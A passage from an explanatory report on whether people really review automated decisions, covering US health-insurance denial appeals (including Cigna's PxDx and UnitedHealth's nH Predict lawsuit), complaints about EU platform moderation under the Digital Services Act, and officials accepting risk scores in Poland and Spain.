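Patients who appeal an insurance denial may already have a bill to pay or a treatment on hold, so they have a much stronger reason to ask for a human than travellers who decline a face scan, who have usually not lost anything yet. Federal rules require many American insurers to report how many denials patients appeal and how many of those the insurer reverses. These figures cover tens of millions of denials a year, which makes them the best available measure of human review on request.

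### From a request to an outside reviewer

Health insurers can refuse coverage before or after treatment. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the patient receives a treatment, so a denial delays or prevents care. A claim is a bill sent to the insurer after treatment, so if it is denied, the patient has usually already received the care and the dispute is over who pays.

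After either kind of denial, the patient can file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. The patient's doctor can often file it for them. If the insurer upholds the denial, some patients can go on to external review, in which someone independent of the insurer decides.

Patients can appeal a denial whether it came from software, a person, or a doctor who signed it because software proposed it. Unlike a European borrower under Article 22, they don't have to show that software made the decision, so they avoid the dispute that took up much of the Uber and SCHUFA cases. But the federal figures don't separate automated denials from the rest, which makes research harder.

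### Appeals per 1,000 denials

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, and more than half of its members are now covered by private insurers through Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. Insurers denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

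KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Its figures come from HealthCare.gov, the federal sales site, and concern bills for care that patients had already received. Insurers denied about 85 million of 451 million in-network claims (19%), and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials. Insurers reversed a little over a third of the appealed denials. KFF reports that they upheld 66%, but its published counts give 63%.

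| Per 1,000 denials in 2024 | Medicare Advantage, before treatment | Marketplace plans, after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 93 | 1 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 | 2 |
| Never appealed | 885 | 997 |

The two columns measure different things. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for Marketplace denials were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A clinic can often fix an administrative error and send in a new bill, but the old claim still counts as denied. Many of the 997 may therefore have had nothing worth appealing.

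KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it covers prior authorisation in both programmes. In 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage and 18% in Marketplace plans. They reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 43% in Marketplace plans. The 67% is lower than the 80.7% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, but it covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't establish a decline. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate from these data what share of denials were appealed in 2025.

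One difference between the programmes may explain part of the remaining gap. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A Marketplace patient has to request that review. In 2024 only about 4% of those who had lost their internal appeal did so, or roughly seven people for every 100,000 original denials. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the automatic step gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal.

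Independent review may give Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to reverse their own denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that losing before the independent reviewer lowers a plan's star rating, a public score people can use to compare plans. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to reverse almost every denial that is appealed, including some that were sound.

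### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Reversal rates are highest for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to these facilities. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

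For every 1,000 denials, insurers reversed 171, upheld nine and never reviewed the other 820. The 95% reversal rate covers only the 180 denials they reviewed, so it doesn't show that 95% of all denials were wrong. Any review on request has this selection problem, because the people who ask may have stronger cases than the rest, or more stamina. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

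The same problem affects the figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Patients did not appeal 885 of every 1,000 denials. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would have been reversed if patients had appealed them all, under five assumptions about those 885.

| Share of the 885 that insurers would have reversed | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| 10% | about 180 |
| 50% | about 535 |
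| 80.7%, as for actual appeals | 807 |
| All | 978 |

Every row fits the published take-up and reversal rates equally well, so the share of denials that would be overturned if appealed could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

A few comparisons offer limited evidence on whether people who appeal have stronger cases than those who don't. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in every year. If the people who appealed in 2019 had by far the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have lowered the reversal rate. Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%) of the large insurers in 2024, so a low appeal rate doesn't guarantee strong appeals. However, the inspector general's figures show that patients in long-term care hospitals appealed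 36% of denials, twice the share for nursing facilities, and won only 36% of the time. This fits the idea that more appeals bring in weaker cases, but the two kinds of care differ in so many ways that the comparison proves little.

The only good way to find the error rate is to have an independent reviewer read the files of randomly chosen denials. The inspector general did this for denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample is small and old, but it suggests an error rate far below the reversal rate. Even so, 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would be more than 500,000 requests.

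### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many states require a doctor at the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed such denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. Cigna's system, PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), lists the illnesses for which the company will pay for each test or treatment. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness that isn't listed for it, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a doctor to sign.

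Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. On those figures, having a nurse and a doctor review each claim would have cost more than the refusals saved.

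One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On internal appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the records contained no earlier diagnosis of the condition the test was meant to detect. Van Terheyden then sought external review, and seven months after the test, a doctor who didn't work for Cigna corrected the mistake, finding the test justified.

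Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the system, saying it identifies claims that Cigna has a right to refuse. He may be right about most of them, since a fixed list can be medically sound. But the list then decides the claims, and the doctor's signature doesn't protect patients whose circumstances the list didn't anticipate.

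The evidence against Cigna's PxDx software comes from company documents and interviews, and is strong for journalism but is not a legal finding. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, but did not rule on whether they were doing so. In a California class action reported by The Hospitalist, Cigna plan members allege that the company broke a state rule requiring thorough, fair and objective reviews.

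The selection problem also affects an argument that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, made in a letter to Cigna. ProPublica reported that she cited a reversal rate of around 80% for appealed denials of prior authorisation. She argued that if that figure was at all typical of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. This was a fair reason to ask Cigna for its data. But patients who appeal a refused operation may have little in common with those who receive a $350 bill, so a high reversal rate among the first group can't establish how many of the second were wrongly billed.

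### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, in Minnesota. They allege that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool to estimate, from the records of similar patients, how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

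The case is best known for the claim that the tool had a "90% error rate". Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the claim was circulating online again in September 2026. The plaintiffs arrived at the figure in their complaint by treating the share of appealed denials that were reversed as the tool's error rate.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a two-stage process. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who alone can issue a denial. The company says these physicians judge each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators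 use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to stay.

That last use still gives the plaintiffs an argument. If the tool predicts that a patient will go home on day 17 and the coordinator schedules a review for that day, the prediction affects when a physician considers ending cover, even if the physician decides independently. Records of how often stays ended on the predicted day, and how often physicians kept patients in longer, would help to show whether the physicians really decide. Uber failed to produce this kind of evidence in Amsterdam.

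Some commentary has connected nH Predict with the inspector general's findings. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed nursing-facility denials, and the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, placed that figure next to earlier reporting on naviHealth's use of AI. But the inspector general studied requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023 and its physicians never relied on it to refuse them. If that is true, the 97% figure is not evidence about the tool. The figure is still awkward for UnitedHealth, because the company says physicians made each of those denials after looking at the individual patient.

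No court has decided whether the central allegation is true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and on how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who make recommendations about care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company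 began using both at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to either one.

The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that they paid for reviews by clinicians and got something less. By August 2026 the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to that argument, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Under Elkins’s (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

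### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Medicare's rules already require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. Since 2024, these insurers have also had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

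Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision and consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Texas and Arizona passed related laws in 2025. The Texas law bars automated systems from making the decision to refuse care, even in part, while Arizona's requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

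These laws require human review only for refusals. Software can still approve a request in seconds, which is good for patients and costs insurers little. A clinician must read the requests that the software would deny, where a mistake does the most harm to the patient. In British hiring, by contrast, the recruiter typically reads the applications that the software selected.

As in Europe, it is hard to prove that a review was only a formality. Cigna could already produce a doctor's signature for each PxDx denial. Reviews that took 1.2 seconds would plainly fail California's test, but they were discovered only because Cigna happened to record how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared every month. A law that required every insurer to keep such records, and to report how often its doctors reject a proposed denial, would be much easier to enforce than one that only requires independent judgment.

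State laws also leave out many people. They generally don't bind employers that insure their own staff, and those plans cover most insured Americans under 65. They also don't govern most of what Medicare Advantage plans do. According to KFF, the Trump administration maintains that state laws regulating AI should not apply at all.

Federal oversight has been light. KFF reports that the government has not used the Marketplace data on denials to supervise insurers. When the inspector general urged CMS to fix the causes of the frequent reversals for nursing facilities, the agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. The Minnesota lawsuit doesn't enforce any clinician rule, since it depends on what UnitedHealth promised its members. CMS is collecting more detailed data from some Medicare Advantage plans in 2026 and expects to require it from all of them in 2027, which would at least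 show which services insurers refuse most often.

### Why so few patients appeal

Some patients don't know that they can appeal a denial. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. The share who believed they had this right was 34% among people with Marketplace plans and 58% among those with Medicare. The question was about outside review, so more people may know that they can complain to the insurer itself. Only one in ten respondents who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

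Giving up can be sensible when the bill is small, since few people would spend several evenings on letters and medical records to recover $135. Former Cigna employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay than appeal, and one internal document estimated that only 5% would challenge a PxDx denial. For patients waiting in hospital, the problem is time. In the inspector general's cases, a denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average, and a family may accept a cheaper alternative because the hospital wants to free the bed.

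AI could remove much of the effort of appealing. A patient can now give a chatbot the denial letter and medical records and get a competent appeal in minutes, and companies are promoting specialised tools for patients and doctors. The figures don't yet show any effect. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, but those years are too early for a fair test, and the 2025 data leave out the number of appeals. An insurer or regulator could test the effect quickly by attaching a draft appeal to a random half of denial letters and comparing how many people in each half appealed and how many won.

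A large rise in appeals would change which claims an insurer could profitably refuse. Suppose each appeal over Cigna's nerve test cost $300 to handle. At the expected appeal rate of 5%, 890 appeals would cost $267,000 and leave most of the $2.4 million in savings intact. If 45% of patients appealed, handling costs would use up the savings, even if Cigna won every appeal. Cigna could then resume paying for the test, or it could have software answer the appeals too, in which case patients would reach a human only through the outside reviewer.

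## Removed posts and closed accounts in the European Union

Social media companies have good reason to let software answer appeals, because they receive millions of them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, prohibits them from leaving the decision to software alone. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reported the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints and had reversed 39% of the disputed decisions at least in part. Those totals do not show how many complaints a person read.

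### From a removed post to an outside reviewer

When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or closes an account, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. A copy goes into a public database run by the European Commission (*Trading nuance for scale*, 2025). Users should be able to see from the statement what to contest, but in a complaint against TikTok, GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues that they often can't tell why the company suspended their account or which rule their post broke.

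Under Article 20, the user can then complain to the platform free of charge, as can someone who reported a post that the platform decided to leave up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, and it must explain the outcome. The article's sixth paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

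Users have a right to human review on request. As with American insurance appeals, they don't have to show that software made the first decision. That decision can be fully automated. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that the DSA allows automated moderation, so users have no right to opt out of it.

Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This is usually free for users, and the platform pays the fees. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, heard from a Czech photographer in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The Centre sided with the photographer because both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March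 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

### Removals, complaints and reversals

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Software removed 93.8% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the previous six months. The later figure included comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights noted, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

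Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of unpaid content in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automated. The automated share was 99% for spam, but only 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement. This total excludes 10.1 million removed Marketplace listings, about half of them removed automatically, and removed ads, which Meta counts for Facebook and Instagram together. Facebook's total therefore can't be meaningfully compared with TikTok's.

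Complaints are somewhat easier to compare because platforms had to use a common reporting template for the first time in early 2026. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives the following figures, calculated from those reports.

| Platform | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | about 36% |
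| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |

The platforms still define a "complaint" differently. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes, so the overall reversal rate of 39% excludes them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a lower rate over a longer period: platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the right began to apply.

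TikTok decided about 14 complaints for every 100 items it removed. The share of removals that users appealed is probably lower, because some complaints concern closed accounts or posts that TikTok left up. Even this rough calculation isn't possible for Facebook because of how Meta divides up its removals. Still, TikTok users who have already lost a post or an account seem much more willing to complain than American travellers are to refuse a face scan.

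TikTok also reports that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct when checked. At that rate, about 2.5 million of its 105 million automated removals would have been wrong. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Both figures could be accurate if many of the reversals concerned accounts, milder restrictions or decisions by human moderators. But outsiders don't know how TikTok checks its decisions, so they shouldn't use the 97.6% figure to judge how often users are right to complain.

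Like the reversal rate for insurance denials, YouTube's low rate is hard to interpret on its own. YouTube may make better first decisions than TikTok, review complaints less generously or receive more hopeless ones. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in six months, more than one for every five complaints it decided. The suspensions leave its reviewers more time for serious complaints if YouTube judged those people correctly, but if it didn't, many users temporarily lost their right to a review because they had complained before.

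### Whether a person reads each complaint

Lawyers can read Article 20(6) in two ways. A 2024 article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, argues that the wording allows humans to supervise the system at a high level without examining every complaint. On this reading, TikTok could let software decide all 15.4 million complaints while qualified employees set the rules and checked samples.

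The stricter reading requires a person to take part in each decision, as does the test in Article 22 of whether a decision was "solely" automated. The text gives this reading some support because it requires staff supervision and, separately, a decision that is not solely automated. If supervision from a distance were enough, the second requirement would add very little. But the stricter reading would also be much more expensive, and employees who had to confirm millions of outcomes could easily start approving them without review.

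TikTok's staffing gives a rough idea of how much time a person could spend on each complaint. TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025. If each spent 30 hours a week for 26 weeks reviewing only complaints, they would have had about 11 minutes per complaint. But moderators also check posts that software flags or users report. If complaints took up a tenth of their time, they would have had a little over a minute for each.

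A minute may be enough to review an advert that someone has posted fifty times, but it is not much for a joke in Slovak that might be a slur, or for an account that TikTok closed because of a pattern over several months. TikTok has also cut its moderation staff. According to Social Media Today, the company reported 6,354 EU moderators in October 2024 and 3,738 for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. The DSA doesn't prevent such cuts because, as Virkkunen acknowledged, it sets no specific rules on how many moderators a platform must employ.

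Human review of every case is possible at a smaller scale. People at Facebook review every formal notice of illegal content except duplicates, to which Meta applies the original decision. Facebook received about 654,000 such notices from users in the first half of 2025, and its median time to act was 9.2 hours. In six months, it handles at least ten times as many complaints.

Platforms must also publish the median time they take to decide a complaint, but this includes the wait in the queue, so a median of nine hours could include only ten seconds of reading. TikTok's reversal rate of 46% makes it unlikely that the platform simply confirms its first decisions, but a second, more careful piece of software could produce the same rate. Only the platforms' internal records could show how often a person really decided.

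### When the platform sends nothing

Few people who lose a complaint take it to an outside body. The large platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, roughly one for every 1,800 rejected complaints. Few American patients with Marketplace plans request an outside review, but they do so far more often than platform users. A removed post usually matters less than a hospital bill, but many users also don't know that the outside bodies exist. Platforms must tell them, but Appeals Centre Europe reports no progress. TikTok promised improvements by the end of 2025 and then didn't answer a follow-up letter.

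Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information. To judge a dispute, it asks the platform for the post in question. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default.

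| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decided for the user by default, without the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Users therefore won 88% of the decisions, but in most of them nobody at the Centre had seen what the user posted. When its staff reviewed the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. By their own count, platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage, or that platforms are too lenient when they review themselves. Both are possible, but default decisions against platforms that send nothing may also explain much of the figure.

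The 59% comes mostly from disputes over posts that platforms had left up. The Centre reviewed more than 2,100 of these, many from organisations that campaign against hate speech, and overturned the platform's decision in 63% of them. It reviewed only 591 disputes from people whose own posts had been removed, and sided with the user in 52%. The 52% is more relevant to a photographer thinking of contesting a removal, although it covers only people who persisted with their dispute and whose posts the platform supplied.

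People who lose a whole account benefit least from the dispute process. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The Centre overturned about a third of the suspensions it could review. A default decision doesn't reopen the account. An influencer who earns a living from an Instagram account is in much the same position as a deactivated Uber driver.

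YouTube initially sent the Centre nothing. It told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards and that it wouldn't share users' data without an agreement. The concern was legitimate, since a dispute can involve private material. The two sides have since signed an agreement and YouTube has begun to send content, so privacy need not prevent outside review.

Platforms may not carry out a dispute body's decision, even when it is based on a full review. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives more detailed figures for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta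 did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of those against Meta.

The writers work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for dispute bodies. The gap between TikTok and Meta is still hard to dismiss, because the same body measured both. The gap also casts doubt on the Commission's claim that outside bodies were "restoring content and accounts" when they overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, because a post is restored only if the platform agrees.

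In 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, the platform reversed its decision after reading the user's explanation, before User Rights had to decide. This happened in more than half of cases at one platform and about 2% at another. These early reversals may be the most valuable part of the system for users, because someone at the platform reviews the case again and the result takes effect at once.

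### A text box and three attachments

The Commission's main action on complaints so far has been against Meta. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and provisionally found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain an appeal or provide evidence (Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Commission officials said they had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms (heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*).

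On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's promises to change and made them legally binding. Meta will add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). It will also let people report illegal content within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 it used to take. Meta has four months to make these changes (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). It avoided a fine (Holt, *Meta avoids a hefty EU fine by making it easier to report*, 2026).

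If the provisional finding was right, Meta reversed about 36% of the decisions that users challenged in late 2025, even though those users could not tell it anything new. Most users who succeeded apparently didn't need to supply a missing fact, unlike the loan applicant with the blank address field. A person or software looked at the same post again and reached a different result, which suggests that many of the first decisions were rough. The text box now makes it possible to test whether users' explanations matter. They do if Meta's reversal rate rises noticeably after March 2027. If the rate stays the same, either users have little to add or nobody is reading what they write.

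Ireland's media regulator, which supervises many of the platforms, opened an investigation into X on 12 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Coimisiún na Meán opened investigation into X over alleged non-compliance*, the regulator is examining whether users can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they reported, and whether the complaint system is easy to find and use. It acted partly on information from HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse.

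Both cases concern access to the complaint system, not whether a person has to read each complaint. Like the GDPR fines, they deal with failures that an inspector can see from outside.

### The case for automated appeals

Platforms have mostly defended automating removals rather than appeals, but their arguments apply to both. TikTok points to the accuracy of its software, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes tests of more advanced AI meant to enforce the rules more accurately. Software can also answer an appeal at once, while Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. That speed matters to someone who loses income every day an account stays closed. If reviewers have to reread millions of spam posts, they also have less time for threats and harassment.

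This argument is convincing for spam, where Facebook already leaves almost everything to software, but weaker for bullying or incitement, where it still relies mostly on people to make the first decision. An appeal decided by the same software would probably repeat the original mistake, so a platform would need a second system that works differently and a way to show that it does.

A compromise would be to let software grant complaints on its own but allow only a person to reject them, as California does for decisions on medical necessity. If software had granted the 46% of complaints that led TikTok to reverse its decision, about 8.3 million would have been left for people to decide. Moderators who spent a tenth of their time on complaints would then have had about two minutes for each instead of one. But software could restore abusive posts, and the people who had reported them would then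 have to complain. The compromise might also require a change in the law, since Article 20 makes no exception for complaints that the user wins.

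## Officials who review risk scores

In many public services, software produces a risk score and a clerk, police officer or prison psychologist decides whether to accept it. This human review is mandatory in every case, whereas a TikTok user whose post disappears has to complain before a person might look at it. But officials in Poland, Spain and Catalonia have accepted the software's result about 95% of the time or more.

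Override rates this low could mean that officials are rubber-stamping the scores or that the software is good. Telling which requires knowing how often the software is wrong, and agencies rarely find that out. Michigan's unemployment agency did, after it had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

### Poland's unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, based on their answers to 24 questions. Eight of the answers, such as age and education, were already on file, and a clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. The software gave each answer up to eight points, added up the points and proposed a profile.

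The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in profile II had access to training, subsidised jobs and most other programmes, while those in profile III had access to almost nothing. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 65% of the unemployed were in profile II, 33% in profile III and 2% in profile I, the category for people who supposedly needed little help. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the profiling also deprived people of a right of appeal, which left the clerk as the main safeguard.

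Clerks had the final say on the profile, but they had to justify their choice only if they disagreed with the software. Accounts of the system often say that clerks changed fewer than 1% of results. Later research supports only the weaker claim that they changed fewer than 4%.

In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, so trust does not explain why clerks agreed with it so often. Some clerks who disagreed with the tool changed its result through the interview answers they picked. For example, a clerk who thought that someone needed a training course could pick answers that led to profile II, and the system would then record that the clerk had accepted its advice. The official rate of disagreement therefore understates how much clerks influenced the results,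 and anyone checking the records would miss that influence.

It is also unclear what would have counted as a wrong result. The law promised help suited to each person's needs, but the labour ministry had tuned the formula on trial data so that about 60% of people would be assigned to profile II and 20% to each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The ministry did no statistical analysis of whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. Clerks could see when a profile didn't suit someone, but nobody could calculate an error rate to compare with the override rate.

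The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the scoring rules after going to court and campaigned against the system. It persuaded the country's Human Rights Commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the profiling in 2018. The ruling was procedural, because a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament had specified which personal data the job centres could use. The government scrapped the system a year later, so the clerks' habit of agreeing with it was never tested in that case.

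### Domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. When a woman reports an assault, an officer goes through a long form with her and marks each item as present or absent. The items cover earlier attacks, the man's behaviour and her own circumstances, such as pregnancy or financial dependence. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines her protection. Officers check on her from time to time at the lowest levels, and at the highest they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. Prosecutors and judges also receive the score.

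Officers can raise the VioGén risk level by hand if they see greater danger. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

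Officers' lack of expertise may explain this more than a lack of time with the woman. An officer spends at least a couple of hours taking a report, whereas Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The 2004 law behind VioGén called for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis sharply reduced them. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of the two main national police forces, had 654 officers in its specialist units for women and children, far fewer than one per station.

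In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón took recordings to the police in which her husband threatened that they would all end up dead. The officer's report listed the risk as low. A judge, relying partly on that report, refused to stop the husband's visits with their two young daughters, and seven months later he killed the girls. VioGén's form at the time was not designed to assess the danger to children. An officer who had heard the recordings could have considered that danger anyway, and the ability to consider what a form leaves out is the main reason to have a person involved.

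One case isn't enough to judge how often officers should have raised the risk level. The Interior Ministry's figures help a little. About 8% of women scored as "negligible" risk and 14% of those scored as "low" risk later reported further harm. These scores were not necessarily mistakes, since some women are harmed even when the risk is low. But if officers raised five of every 100 "low" scores and picked only women who would later report further harm, they would still reach only five of the 14.

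The figures on killings are even harder to interpret. At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these deaths found that 55 of the women had negligible or low scores. Whether 55 is a lot depends on what share of all assessed women received such scores. According to the psychologist in charge of VioGén, a killing follows roughly one report in ten thousand, so even a very good officer could seldom foresee one.

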